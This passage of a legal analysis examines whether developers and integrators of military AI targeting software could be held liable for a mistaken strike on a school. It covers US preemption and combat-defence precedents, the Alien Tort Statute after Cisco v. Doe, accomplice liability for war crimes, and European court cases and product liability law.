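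The court added that the exception applies whether the military chooses its target "wisely or foolishly", and even if the target does not serve the purpose the military believes it does. This fits Minab well. The court also read the exception into the Public Vessels Act, a maritime statute that does not contain it. The Minab families would therefore gain little in the Ninth Circuit by suing the government under maritime law.

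The companies had no sovereign immunity, but the court held that federal law preempted the claims against them. It reasoned that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs force in an authorised operation. Aegis was meant partly to protect American sailors, but not to protect enemy forces or people associated with them. A state that made the manufacturers liable would create a duty where Congress had intended none. The passengers' families got nothing from the lawsuit, although the government separately paid the estates without admitting fault.

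A lawyer for the Minab families would try to limit *Koohi* to its facts. The court mentioned that the airliner had left a partly military airport, was flying near a combat zone and had failed to identify itself to the *Vincennes* as civilian. The school had its own entrance and was fenced off from the base, and planners had years to look at it. These differences are real but may not be enough, because the court's rule depends on whether the military directed force at the victims in an authorised operation, and at Minab the military aimed at the building they were in.

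### A missile that hit American Marines

Another court soon extended *Koohi* to American victims. In January 1991, during the Gulf War, an Air Force jet fired a Maverick missile that struck a Marine vehicle near the Kuwaiti border. The families of six dead Marines sued the missile's maker, Hughes Aircraft, alleging a manufacturing defect instead of a design defect to keep the case outside *Boyle*. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (1993), a federal trial judge in Los Angeles dismissed the suit before the families could gather evidence.

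The judge gave two grounds for preemption. One applies to sophisticated equipment that is useful only in combat and has no civilian counterpart. A trial about such equipment would reveal how it works, and could reveal where the government had accepted lower quality to save time or money. The judge contrasted the Maverick with a military truck whose basic design had not changed since the Second World War.

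Claude would not qualify under this ground because ordinary businesses also use it, though Maven's targeting functions might. But the judge also relied on the fact that nobody can field-test a particular Maverick missile and then use it, because the missile destroys itself when it works. By contrast, the military can run targeting software through as many exercises as it likes.

The other ground covers any product that fails in combat, however simple it is. The judge thought manufacturers should not slow wartime production for fear of lawsuits, and that the government could discipline a bad supplier by ending its contracts or prosecuting it. He also thought that families of the war dead should not receive different compensation depending on whether a defect or a bad order caused the death. The point about speed could help an AI vendor, since the Pentagon's strategy in early 2026 called for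 rapid deployment.

### Abu Ghraib and the broadest version of the defence

*Koohi* and *Bentzlin* were about weapons that American forces had fired. In *Saleh v. Titan Corporation* (2009), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the defence to contractors whose own employees had allegedly hurt people.

The Army did not have enough trained staff at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, so it hired interpreters from Titan and interrogators from CACI. Former detainees and the widows of others alleged that the companies' employees had taken part in beatings, electric shocks and other torture. The trial judge dismissed the tort claims against Titan because its interpreters had worked entirely under military command. He let the claims against CACI continue because its managers had kept some authority over the interrogators.

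The appeals court ruled for both companies by two votes to one. Judge Laurence Silberman wrote that the exception's policy was "simply the elimination of tort from the battlefield". Under his test, federal law preempts a claim if the contractor was integrated into combatant activities and the military retained command authority over them. The contractor did not have to show that anyone had ordered the conduct. Silberman worried that trials would require soldiers to give depositions, and that contractors and the military would blame each other in court. He also saw no reason for 50 states and the District of Columbia to apply their own tort rules to a foreign battlefield.

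Even this test had a gap that might matter for software, because many AI contracts specify only the results and leave the method to the company. Silberman accepted that the military does not keep command authority under such a contract.

Judge Merrick Garland dissented, pointing out that the FTCA expressly excludes contractors. He compared the contracts for interrogators and interpreters to the air conditioner in *Boyle*, because the government had ordered a service and had not told anyone to abuse prisoners. If courts could extend one of the Act's exceptions to contractors, he saw no reason why they could not extend others. The foreign-country exception, for example, would end every suit against a contractor over an injury abroad.

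Garland also noticed that the majority had given contractors more protection than soldiers. A soldier escapes a tort suit under the Westfall Act only if acting within the scope of the job, and nobody had certified this for the contractors. The Pentagon had warned contractors in 2008 that they could face civil liability, and refused to write broader protection into its rules.

But Garland distinguished *Koohi*, because sailors had fired the weapon in that case, while nobody claimed that the military had authorised the abuse at Abu Ghraib. Palantir's lawyers would quote that passage, since it comes from the best-known judge to criticise the defence.

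### The plane crash near Kabul

The Third and Fourth Circuits later adopted Silberman's test but gave it a narrower purpose, which was to stop states from regulating the military's battlefield conduct and decisions. In *Badilla v. Midwest Air Traffic Control Service* (2021), the Second Circuit accepted that purpose and decided that it also required a narrower test.

One night in October 2010, a cargo plane hit a mountain near Kabul, killing all eight people on board. An employee of Midwest, a military contractor, was controlling traffic from the airport tower. He had cancelled the plane's permission to land so that a faster airliner could go first, asked the pilot to keep flying east, and said he would tell him when to turn. He could not see the plane and did not know the height of the surrounding terrain. Midwest argued that federal law preempted the claims of the crew's families because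 Air Force officers were in charge of the tower.

The court held that this was not enough. Federal law displaces a claim only if:

1. the contractor's part in combatant activities gave rise to it; and
2. the military "specifically authorized or directed" the conduct that the plaintiffs complain about.

The military had given Midwest general permission to direct aircraft, but nobody had told the controller to send this plane east. Midwest also argued that the suit indirectly challenged the military's decision not to equip the tower with terrain warnings. The court rejected this argument too, because by that reasoning any claim against a contractor could be treated as a challenge to the military's failure to prevent the contractor's mistake.

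The Second Circuit added that the claims in *Koohi* would still fail under its test, because the military had fired the missile in an authorised action. In a footnote, it explained that the government is the decision-maker in such a case even if it never gave the manufacturer a reasonably precise specification. This helps AI vendors a great deal, because the lack of a precise specification is often their biggest problem under *Boyle*.

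The Supreme Court declined to review *Badilla* in 2023, as the US government had recommended (Hellman 2023, *SCOTUS Denies Cert in Case about Preemption When Military Contractors Perform Combat-Related Functions*). Three years later, the Court relied on *Badilla*.

### The bombing at Bagram

In 2016, Fluor Corporation provided logistics at Bagram Airfield, the largest US base in Afghanistan. Under a policy called "Afghan First", the military required its contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible. Officials vetted a man named Ahmad Nayeb, learned that he had been involved with the Taliban, and approved him anyway. A Fluor subcontractor gave him a job in a vehicle yard.

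Base rules required Fluor to escort Nayeb whenever he left his work site and to keep him in constant view. The Army's investigation found that Fluor's supervisors did not clearly understand who was responsible for him. Nayeb slept on the job, left his work area without a reason, and checked out tools he did not need. He used those tools to build a bomb on the base. At the end of his shifts, Fluor relied on another Afghan employee's sign-out system instead of escorting him to the gate.

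On Veterans Day, Nayeb went missing for nearly an hour and walked towards a five-kilometre race. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, tried to question him, Nayeb detonated his suicide vest, killing five people and wounding 17. Hencely survived with a fractured skull and permanent brain injuries. The Army concluded that Hencely had probably prevented a far greater tragedy, and that Fluor's poor supervision was the main contributing factor.

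Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The Fourth Circuit applied the test from *Saleh* and held that federal law preempted his claims even if Fluor had broken the military's rules.

On 22 April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that decision by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority, which included the Court's three liberal justices. He first noted that no statute or constitutional provision expressly preempts a suit like Hencely's. The Fourth Circuit had relied on *Boyle*, but *Boyle* protects a contractor when the government told it to do the very thing the plaintiff complains about. The Army had told Fluor to hire Afghans but had not told it to leave Nayeb unsupervised, and Fluor could have obeyed both the Army and South Carolina law by supervising him. Thomas quoted Garland's dissent repeatedly and borrowed its air-conditioner comparison.

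Thomas then considered whether the combatant-activities exception could support a separate defence. He wrote that the exception protects the government's decisions. The Court assumed, without deciding, that this interest can displace state law. Even so, Thomas wrote, using a sentence from *Badilla*, state law conflicts with that interest only if the challenged action "can reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision" and state law would conflict with that decision. He did not repeat the Second Circuit's requirement of specific authorisation, but his holding covers conduct that the government "neither ordered nor authorized".

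Fluor also argued, with the federal government's support, that the Constitution's grant of war powers to Congress and the president by itself bars state tort suits against contractors in a combat zone. Thomas answered that in 1804 the Court had made a Navy captain pay for seizing a Danish ship during an undeclared war with France, even though he was following orders, because the orders went beyond what Congress had authorised. He added that during the Second World War the Court had let Pennsylvania enforce its milk-price rules against a dairy that supplied soldiers at a base in the state.

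### Justice Alito's dissent

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had been in the majority in *Saleh*. Alito argued that the Constitution excludes the states from war, so their tort law cannot apply to a claim bound up with military policy. He did not defend the Fourth Circuit's rule.

He thought Hencely's claim was one of these. Fluor planned to blame the military, and would ask why officers had let a former Taliban member work on the base. The jury would then have to judge a policy that accepted some danger to build trust with Afghans. The lawyers could demand secret documents and question commanders under oath, and the government might have to claim the state secrets privilege to stop them. Active-duty soldiers who brought such suits could end up challenging their own commanders' judgment.

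Alito also warned that the trial might have to apply Afghan law, because South Carolina normally applies the law of the place of injury. The Afghan civil code covers causation in one sentence, and an American judge might have to consult Islamic jurisprudence for the rest. Thomas replied that American courts have long applied foreign law, and that both sides had relied on South Carolina law anyway.

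Garland had already offered an answer to most of the practical worries in *Saleh*. A judge can postpone a soldier's deposition until the end of the war if necessary, cancel a burdensome demand for evidence, and enforce the usual privileges. This answer seems adequate for a case like Hencely's, where the main evidence is about how an employee was supervised. It is less convincing for Minab, where the disputed evidence would include the target file, the warnings and what the commander knew.

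### The case after the Supreme Court's decision

The ruling did not establish that Fluor was liable. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit with several difficult questions still open.

One question is how far Fluor can blame the military, which is not a defendant. If a jury finds that the military was solely responsible, Fluor owes nothing. If both were at fault and South Carolina law applies, Fluor could have to pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages, because South Carolina can hold each wrongdoer liable for the full loss. Fluor could still use the military's mistakes to argue against punitive damages.

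A trial would therefore test one of the majority's premises, that a court could decide Hencely's claims without judging whether the military had acted reasonably. The Fourth Circuit had reached that conclusion and Thomas relied on it, but Alito thought it was wrong. If the trial became an argument about the Afghan First policy, other contractors would use it to ask for preemption in their own cases.

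After this decision, *Saleh* can hardly survive as a general rule, because the Supreme Court rejected the same test when the Fourth Circuit used it. *Saleh*'s alternative ground, that the Constitution keeps state law out of war, has the same problem. The Third Circuit's version of the test is also in doubt, even though that court used it to let a case against a contractor continue.

### When a model proposes the target

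Suppose Maven recommends the Minab school as a target. A summary by Claude describes the building as a barracks and omits the analyst's note that it had become a school. An officer spends a minute reading the summary and approves the strike. There is no public evidence that this happened. Under *Hencely*, the court must ask whether the challenged action was the military's own. The answer depends on whether the challenged action is the strike or the defect in the software.

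The vendor would say that the harm arose from the strike, not the summary, and that the children died because an American officer chose a building and American forces fired at it. That decision to use force was the immediate cause of every death at Minab. In Hencely's case, no military decision to use force came between Fluor's carelessness and his injuries. Nayeb was an enemy who was able to attack Americans because Fluor, a contractor, had failed to watch him.

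The vendor could also argue that a jury would have to judge the military. To decide whether the summary caused the deaths, jurors would have to ask why the officer spent only a minute on it, what else the officer knew and whether a reasonable commander would have checked. The Fourth Circuit said Hencely's claims did not involve military judgments of this kind. The Second Circuit, whose test the Supreme Court quoted, had considered an automated system that allegedly helped sailors misidentify a target and concluded that federal law would still preempt the claims.

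The families would say that they are challenging the defect. The officer decided to strike a military building. Nobody in the Pentagon decided that Claude should leave out the word "school", just as nobody in the Army decided that Nayeb should walk around unsupervised. The Pentagon asked for software that would help it find lawful targets, and a state rule requiring such software to be accurate would serve that purpose. *Hencely* requires a conflict between state law and the military's decision, and such a conflict is hard to find here.

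They could also compare Claude to the air traffic controller in *Badilla*. The military had given him general permission to direct planes, but it had not authorised the particular instruction that sent the plane into a mountain. Similarly, the Pentagon authorised Maven to recommend targets in general but did not direct it to recommend a school. The comparison's weakness is that a civilian pilot followed the controller's instruction, whereas a military officer would have acted on Maven's recommendation.

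The families' best argument may be that accepting the combat defence would undermine the duty to warn in *Boyle*. Suppose a company knows that its targeting system confuses schools with barracks and hides this from the Pentagon. It loses the *Boyle* defence because it failed to warn. If it can still win because an officer fired the missile, the duty to warn means very little for products that the military uses to choose targets in war, and it would be strange to drop that duty for the products that can kill the most people.

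The families' reading of *Hencely* is stronger than the vendor's, at least for a defect that the military did not know about, but the precedents favour the vendor. *Koohi* also involved an unknown defect, since nobody had ordered that Aegis should contribute to mistaking an airliner for a fighter, and the manufacturers still won.

Under the vendor's argument, human approval of a strike helps the vendor in court. If an officer approves each target, the company can call the strike the military's own decision, whereas if the software launched the weapon by itself, the company would have to argue that deploying the system was enough to make the strike the military's decision. Amodei's statement that a human makes the final decision is therefore useful to Anthropic as a legal defence, whether or not it shows that the human reviews targets carefully.

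### Applying the defence to the four faults

The vendor's defence is strongest when the harm arose from stale government data. The government kept the record, and commanders reportedly chose to rely on old intelligence despite warnings. Both are the military's conduct, so a claim that depends on faulting that conduct would probably fail even if the court accepted the families' reading of *Hencely*.

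If the court focuses on the strike, a claim against the developer over a model's error fails, as the claim in *Koohi* did. If it focuses on the defect, the claim survives unless the Pentagon knowingly accepted that kind of error. A contract that allowed one serious omission in every 1,000 summaries would help the vendor with this defence as well as under *Boyle*, because the families would be challenging an official's choice about accuracy. If the error came from a vision model that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced, a court could treat the agency's training choices as the military's own, because the agency is part of the Pentagon.

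The families' best chance is a claim based on integration error. If Palantir's contract required Maven to show the age of each record on the approval screen, and Maven did not, the case would look much like Hencely's. Palantir would have departed from the military's instructions, and a state rule requiring the same display would not conflict with those instructions. The Army's report blaming Fluor made Hencely's case far easier, and a Pentagon finding that Palantir had broken its contract would do the same for the families. Bloomberg's account of the unreleased review mentions no such finding. If officials chose a screen that did not show the records' ages, the claim should fail, as it would under *Boyle*.

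When people rely on the system without checking its output, that is mostly the military's own conduct. The families could still claim that the vendor's design discouraged checking, and the result would again depend on who chose the feature. If the Pentagon had asked for one-click approval because it wanted to strike 1,000 targets in a day, applying state law would interfere with a decision about how to fight, and the vendor should win.

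### What *Hencely* leaves undecided

The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the combatant-activities exception can sometimes displace state law in a suit against a contractor, and it still ruled against Fluor. A later court could hold that contractors have no combat defence beyond *Boyle* and *Yearsley*. Anthropic would then be in a weak position if no official had approved the defect.

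It also did not say how its reasoning applies to *procurement contracts*, under which the government buys a product. Thomas noted that *Boyle* concerned procurement, while Fluor had a contract to perform services. A vendor could argue that *Hencely* is a case about services and does not affect the weapons cases. The families would reply that both of *Boyle*'s examples of suits that can go ahead involve products, a stock helicopter and an air conditioner, and that Thomas relied on those examples.

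Maven partly fits both categories. The Pentagon buys access to software, but the vendor may also update it, connect it to new data and send engineers to help people use it. If an engineer at a command centre changed a setting and hid a warning, *Hencely* would apply quite directly, and the question would be whether an officer had authorised the change. If the warning had been missing since delivery, the vendor would call the omission a product defect and cite *Koohi*.

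Neither opinion in *Hencely* mentions *Koohi*, so *Koohi* remains a precedent in the Ninth Circuit. A federal trial judge in California must follow it unless it is clearly irreconcilable with the Supreme Court's decision. Its reasoning looks vulnerable because the Ninth Circuit treated the creation of a duty of care as the conflict with federal law, and Thomas rejected a similar argument from the Fourth Circuit. But the result can be defended on the Second Circuit's ground that the military fired the missile. A trial judge in California would probably dismiss a Minab claim on that basis, and the families would have to persuade an appeals court to reconsider.

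*Bentzlin* is more open to challenge. It is a trial court decision, so it is not binding precedent. A missile with a manufacturing defect is also, by definition, not what the government ordered, which resembles Fluor's failure to follow its instructions. The judge's concern about military secrets is still valid, but the state secrets privilege already addresses it.

American service members might therefore have a better case than the Minab families. If Maven mislabelled a Marine vehicle and a US aircraft destroyed it, *Feres* would bar the Marines' relatives from suing the government, but they could sue the vendor. *Koohi*'s rule that nobody owes a duty of care to the people the military attacks would be hard to apply to them, because the software is partly meant to protect American troops. The vendor would still argue that the strike was the military's decision, but six justices let Hencely's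 claim continue, and he was also a soldier.

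## Claims for war crimes and claims in courts outside the United States

Preemption displaces state law, so an injured foreigner might try to avoid it by suing under international law. For about 40 years, the Alien Tort Statute (ATS) offered a way to do this. The statute dates from 1789 and lets federal courts hear a foreigner's suit over a tort "committed in violation of the law of nations", the old name for international law.

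### The Alien Tort Statute

Congress wrote the Alien Tort Statute with diplomats in mind. In 1784 a man assaulted a French diplomat in Philadelphia, and France complained, but the national government had no court that could hear the case. The statute was then almost never used for two centuries, until an appeals court in 1980 let a Paraguayan father use it to sue the police official who had allegedly tortured his son to death.

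The Supreme Court first interpreted the Alien Tort Statute (ATS) in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the case that also ended the headquarters doctrine. The Court rejected the kidnapped doctor's ATS claim but allowed judges to recognise new claims in some cases. The international rule had to be as definite and widely accepted as the rules against three offences that the English jurist William Blackstone listed in 1769: piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors.

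An ATS claim of this kind was a federal claim, so a contractor could not argue that state law was interfering in a war. The plaintiffs also did not have to show that a product was defective, but they had to prove a violation of international law, which is much harder than proving carelessness.

### The Abu Ghraib verdict

CACI, the interrogation contractor that won in *Saleh*, faced another group of former Abu Ghraib detainees in Virginia. They sued in 2008, bringing 20 claims under the ATS and state tort law. After 16 years of motions and appeals, only two were left, according to Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms Jury Verdict Abu Ghraib Case*. Both were ATS claims, for conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment.

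A conspiracy claim fit the evidence. In the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Victory for Abu Ghraib Torture Survivors*, the plaintiffs' lawyers say military investigators concluded that CACI employees had conspired with soldiers to "soften up" prisoners. A plaintiff who proves a conspiracy does not have to show that a company employee struck anyone. In November 2024, a jury awarded each of the three remaining plaintiffs $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, for a total of $42 million.

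The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict 2–1 on 12 March 2026. Defence lawyers Koesters and Lemons wrote that the decision had opened contractors to conspiracy claims based on their military customers' actions, and that the same theory could conceivably extend to AI targeting systems. Their warning is now out of date because the decision stood for less than six months.

### *Cisco v. Doe*

In the case that undid it, members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, alleged that the American technology company Cisco had designed a surveillance system called Golden Shield for the Chinese authorities. They said that Cisco's engineers in California built tools to identify Falun Gong members online, that Cisco's marketing promoted the system for the campaign against them, and that the police used it to find and torture them. They claimed that Cisco had *aided and abetted* these violations,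 meaning that it had helped someone else commit them. The Ninth Circuit let the claim go ahead in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023).

The US Supreme Court reversed on 23 June 2026 in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. In an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, six justices held that courts may not create any new claims under the ATS for violations of international law. Barrett reasoned that such claims always touch foreign policy and that the power to create a right to sue belongs to Congress. Because courts could not create a claim for the violation itself, they could not create one for aiding and abetting it.

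One plaintiff, a US citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which imposes liability on a person who "subjects" someone to torture. Eight justices agreed that this statute does not cover people who only help a torturer. Justice Sonia Sotomayor disagreed, giving the example of a company that sets up a torture chamber with all the necessary tools.

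In her dissent on the ATS, which Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, Sotomayor doubted that the suits had caused much trouble. Plaintiffs had filed only about 300 by 2022, and 52 had succeeded. Barrett observed that many defendants had nevertheless paid large settlements.

The Fourth Circuit overturned the Abu Ghraib verdict soon afterwards. The plaintiffs had argued that their claims corresponded to piracy, which *Cisco* had left alone. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026), they argued that CACI, like pirates, had committed cruelty for profit, without a government's authority and beyond the reach of any foreign state. The argument failed, and on 28 August the Fourth Circuit's *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026) withdrew the court's March opinion and ordered the trial court to dismiss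 the case. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum, who had dissented in March, added that piracy means robbery at sea.

On 30 November the three men asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026). Their chances look poor, because they need at least two of the six justices in the *Cisco* majority to accept a generous reading of its opinion from five months earlier.

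### What is left of the route

The Alien Tort Statute itself supports no claim by the Minab families, because a missile strike on a school is not piracy and does not involve an ambassador or a safe conduct.

Arnold & Porter's *The End of the ATS Road* (2026) lists other statutes that plaintiffs may try, but none fits. The Torture Victim Protection Act covers killings under the authority of a foreign nation, not the United States, and allows suits only against individuals. The Anti-Terrorism Act is for American victims, and the Trafficking Victims Protection Reauthorization Act covers forced labour and trafficking.

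The remaining option is to use the ATS only to get into federal court and to sue there under state or foreign tort law. The Falun Gong plaintiffs are trying this with claims for assault, battery and false imprisonment, and both sides filed briefs in the Ninth Circuit on 2 September. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026), whose author joined a brief for the plaintiffs, argues that the statute plainly allows this because it requires a tort that violates international law but does not specify which law must supply the right to sue. Cisco replies that this would extend federal courts' power beyond what the Constitution permits.

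Even if the plaintiffs win, the Minab families would gain little, because foreigners can usually already sue an American company in federal court if more than $75,000 is at stake. A claim under state law would also face the preemption defences that ATS claims used to avoid. Pleading Iranian law might not avoid those defences either. An American court would apply Iranian law only through a state's choice-of-law rules, and a vendor would argue that federal law displaces those rules too.

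### Why an honest error is not a war crime

The families would have had a weak ATS case over Minab even before *Cisco*, because it would have been hard to prove that the vendor had the required state of mind. Intentionally directing an attack at civilians is a war crime. A commander who strikes a school in the honest belief that it is a barracks has made a mistake, perhaps a negligent one, but has not intended to attack civilians. However, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated recklessness as enough in some cases, so a commander who knew that the intelligence was badly out of date and struck anyway comes closer to committing a war crime.

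A vendor is one step further away, since it would be liable only as an accomplice. Courts have disagreed about what an accomplice must have in mind:

- Under the stricter test, the accomplice must act with the *purpose* of helping the crime happen. The Second and Fourth Circuits required this in ATS cases, and the treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC) uses similar words.
- Under the looser test, it is enough that the accomplice gives substantial help *knowing* that it will assist the crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal applied this test, and so did the Ninth Circuit in *Cisco*.

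American tort law has its own test for aiding and abetting. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court asked whether the defendant "consciously and culpably" took part in the wrong so as to help it succeed. Relatives of a man killed by the Islamic State in an Istanbul nightclub had sued three social media companies for letting the group use their platforms. The relatives lost because the companies had treated the group like any other user.

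An unintentional model error meets none of these tests. If Claude omits the word "school" from a summary and nobody at Anthropic knows, nobody there knows of a crime, let alone intends to assist one. The same is true even if Anthropic knew that its model omits a fact from one file in 1,000. That knowledge could support a claim for failure to warn, but knowing that a product will sometimes cause accidents is different from knowing that a customer is attacking civilians.

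The other faults are no easier to treat as war crimes by the vendor. Palantir did not write the outdated record, and designing a screen badly is ordinary negligence. Even if Palantir knows that officers approve targets without checking them, it knows of carelessness rather than a plan to kill civilians.

### A vendor that knows

Suppose a vendor supplies targeting software to a foreign air force and sends engineers to support it. In March, one engineer notices that officers are using the software to find ambulances, and that aircraft have struck 14 ambulances. She sends the logs to the company's lawyers. The managers renew the contract in June without asking the air force any questions. In August, at the air force's request, they deliver an update that recognises ambulances faster.

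The company has no guilty knowledge until the engineer's report in March. The June renewal could then satisfy the looser test, provided that the software makes a substantial difference to the attacks. Purpose would still be hard to prove at that point, because the managers may want only the money. But the company made the August update to order, and the update has no obvious use except the unlawful one, so a jury could infer that the managers meant to help. The update also distinguishes the company from the defendants in *Taamneh*, which had built nothing specially for the Islamic State.

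None of this would now support a claim under the Alien Tort Statute (ATS). Plaintiffs made very similar allegations against Cisco and lost without any court deciding whether the allegations were true. The victims could still sue under state tort law, and the vendor's combat defence would be weaker than usual because the US military made none of the decisions.

If the customer were the US military, the vendor would argue that the military itself decided to carry out the attacks. The victims could respond with the 1804 case that Justice Thomas cited in *Hencely*, in which a naval captain had to pay damages for obeying an unlawful order. It would be strange for a software company to have more protection than the captain, but the vendor could cite *Koohi* in its defense.

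A company cannot safely avoid knowledge by telling its engineers not to look, because American courts treat a person who suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it as knowing it. But a developer is not deliberately avoiding knowledge if its model runs on a classified network that it has no right to inspect. Amodei's statement that he did not know what Claude had done at Minab would therefore be helpful to the defense here, where the claim depends on knowledge, although it would be damaging in a negligence case.

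### Criminal charges against company staff

In the ambulance case, the managers could also face prison. After the Second World War, a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz, and his deputy, because they knew that the SS was using it to kill people. Both men were hanged. The court acquitted the firm's technician, who had no power over the sales. By that reasoning, the engineer who reported the ambulance strikes is unlikely to be convicted, but the managers who read her report are at serious risk.

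In a more recent case, a Dutch court sentenced the trader Frans van Anraat to 15 years in 2005 for complicity in war crimes. Van Anraat, who is Dutch, had sold Iraq the main ingredient of mustard gas in the 1980s. Victims brought a civil claim against another Dutch supplier, Otjiaha. In September 2026, the appeals court in The Hague held that the company was not liable for raw materials it had allegedly supplied for mustard gas, according to Drimble's *Hof* (2026).

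Anyone at a vendor is very unlikely to be prosecuted over Minab. The US War Crimes Act applies to Americans, but the Justice Department decides whether to use it, and would be accusing a US government supplier of helping US forces commit a war crime. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over events on its territory, but this would also expose Iran's conduct there to investigation. Germany and some other countries can prosecute war crimes committed anywhere, but their prosecutors would still need proof of intent or knowledge.

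### Kunduz

Some victims of air strikes have brought claims in European courts, mostly against the country whose forces were responsible. The best-known German case concerns an air strike near Kunduz, in Afghanistan. On 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters stole two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank. Early the next morning, a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered American jets to bomb the tankers. An informant had said that only insurgents were there, but local people had come to collect the fuel, and dozens of civilians died.

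German prosecutors closed their investigation of Klein in 2010 because he had believed that he was attacking insurgents. A widow with six children and a father who had lost two sons then sued Germany for compensation. The Federal Court of Justice rejected their claims in 2016. It held that German law on officials' liability does not apply to the army's combat operations abroad, and that Klein had in any case done what he could to check for civilians with the means he had that night.

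In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court doubted the first reason but let the result stand because of the second. The families received no damages, although Germany had earlier given many of them $5,000 each without admitting fault.

On the second reason, Minab looks worse for the military than Kunduz. Klein had a few hours at night to decide, while the planners of the Minab strike had years, satellite images and a note from their own analyst. If German forces had struck the school on the same facts, a German court might well find a breach of duty, and would then have to decide whether the army is liable for combat abroad at all.

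### Hawija

Dutch courts have been more willing to question the military. In June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside destroyed much of the surrounding neighbourhood. DutchNews (2023) reports at least 85 deaths, while the Dutch news agency ANP reports at least 70. Eleven claimants, including the town's mayor, sued the Netherlands, which said its forces could not have known the bombing would hit civilians.

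The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Victims of Hawija bombing vs State of The Netherlands* reports that in January 2024 the district court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to support that statement with information and documents, and it lists the case as ongoing. The Minab families would want the same kind of order, but an American judge would probably refuse it once the U.S. government claimed the state secrets privilege.

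The same court had already ruled against the government over a 2007 attack in Afghanistan's Chora valley, where Dutch forces bombed a residential compound and killed about 20 civilians. The government said the Taliban had been using the buildings, but the court held that the government had not sufficiently explained the basis for that belief and ordered compensation (Al Arabiya, 2022). If Dutch courts keep to this approach, a government that relied on an AI summary would have to show what the summary was based on, not just that the system had marked the building as military.

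The Dutch government still denies liability for Hawija. In June 2026 the defence minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz, refused to pay individual victims voluntarily, saying it would set a precedent and be hard to do fairly, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026). The government is funding help for the community instead, and her predecessor apologised in Hawija earlier that year.

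These cases do not give the Minab families a way to sue the United States in Europe. A country's courts can judge its own army, but international law gives foreign states immunity for what their armed forces do in war. The International Court of Justice confirmed this immunity in 2012, when it held that Italy had wrongly let its courts hear claims against Germany over Nazi war crimes.

### Suing the vendor where the missile landed

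State immunity protects states, so a vendor cannot rely on it simply because it sold software to one. An Iranian court could accept a claim against Palantir or Anthropic and would probably rule for the families, but collecting the money would be difficult because neither company is likely to have assets in Iran.

The families would have to take the judgment to a country where the vendor has property. Most American states enforce foreign money judgments, but not if the foreign legal system lacks impartial courts or fair procedures, or if the court had no proper jurisdiction over the defendant. In *Bank Melli Iran v. Pahlavi* (1995), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce Iranian judgments against the late Shah's sister because she could not have had a fair trial in Iran. A company that helped the US military bomb Iran could make the same argument, and would add that it had never done business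 there. I do not expect any American court to enforce such a judgment.

An American court is more likely to enforce a foreign judgment against the vendor if it comes from a country with independent courts. If an American strike hit a house in Poland by mistake, for example, a Californian judge would have much less reason to reject a Polish judgment. The vendor would probably dispute the Polish court's jurisdiction, or argue that enforcing the judgment would undermine American policy on combat claims. Military agreements can also block such suits from the start. During the occupation of Iraq, an order by the American-led authorities protected contractors from Iraqi courts for work done under their contracts.

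The families could instead start by suing in a European country where the vendor has a subsidiary. Under EU rules, a claimant can sue a company where it has its registered seat, head office or main place of business. But the subsidiary is liable only for its own conduct. If engineers in Munich had designed Maven's approval screen, a German court could hear a claim against the subsidiary that employed them. If the Munich office only sold software to hospitals, the families would have no claim against it.

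### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law is about to become more favourable to people injured by software. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Under the directive, the families would not have to argue that Maven is a product because it resembles an aeronautical chart.

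The directive makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Makers of defective components can be liable too, so both an integrator and a developer could be liable. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the injury, a court can presume either one once the claimant shows that it is likely. The vendor also cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that someone else, such as the officer who approved the strike, was careless.

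Unlike the EU's AI Act, the directive does not exempt military systems, and it has no equivalent of the *Boyle* defence. A manufacturer can escape liability if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, but a specification in a purchase contract is probably not such a requirement.

The directive comes too late for the Minab families, since the strike happened in February, and it would not have helped them much anyway. It works through the national laws of EU countries, and EU conflict-of-laws rules decide when those laws apply. In a product case, a court looks first to the law of the country where the victim lived, if the product was marketed there, and then to the law of the country where the buyer acquired it. Nobody marketed Maven in Iran, and the Pentagon acquired it in the United States, so a European court would normally apply American law.

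The answer could be different for software bought in Europe. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025 for its military headquarters in Belgium. If NATO acquired a new version there after the directive took effect, and a defect in it led to a strike on a family in Iraq, Belgian law would apply under the same rules, because nobody had marketed the product where the victims lived. The family could then use the directive despite living outside the EU, if a European court had jurisdiction over the vendor.

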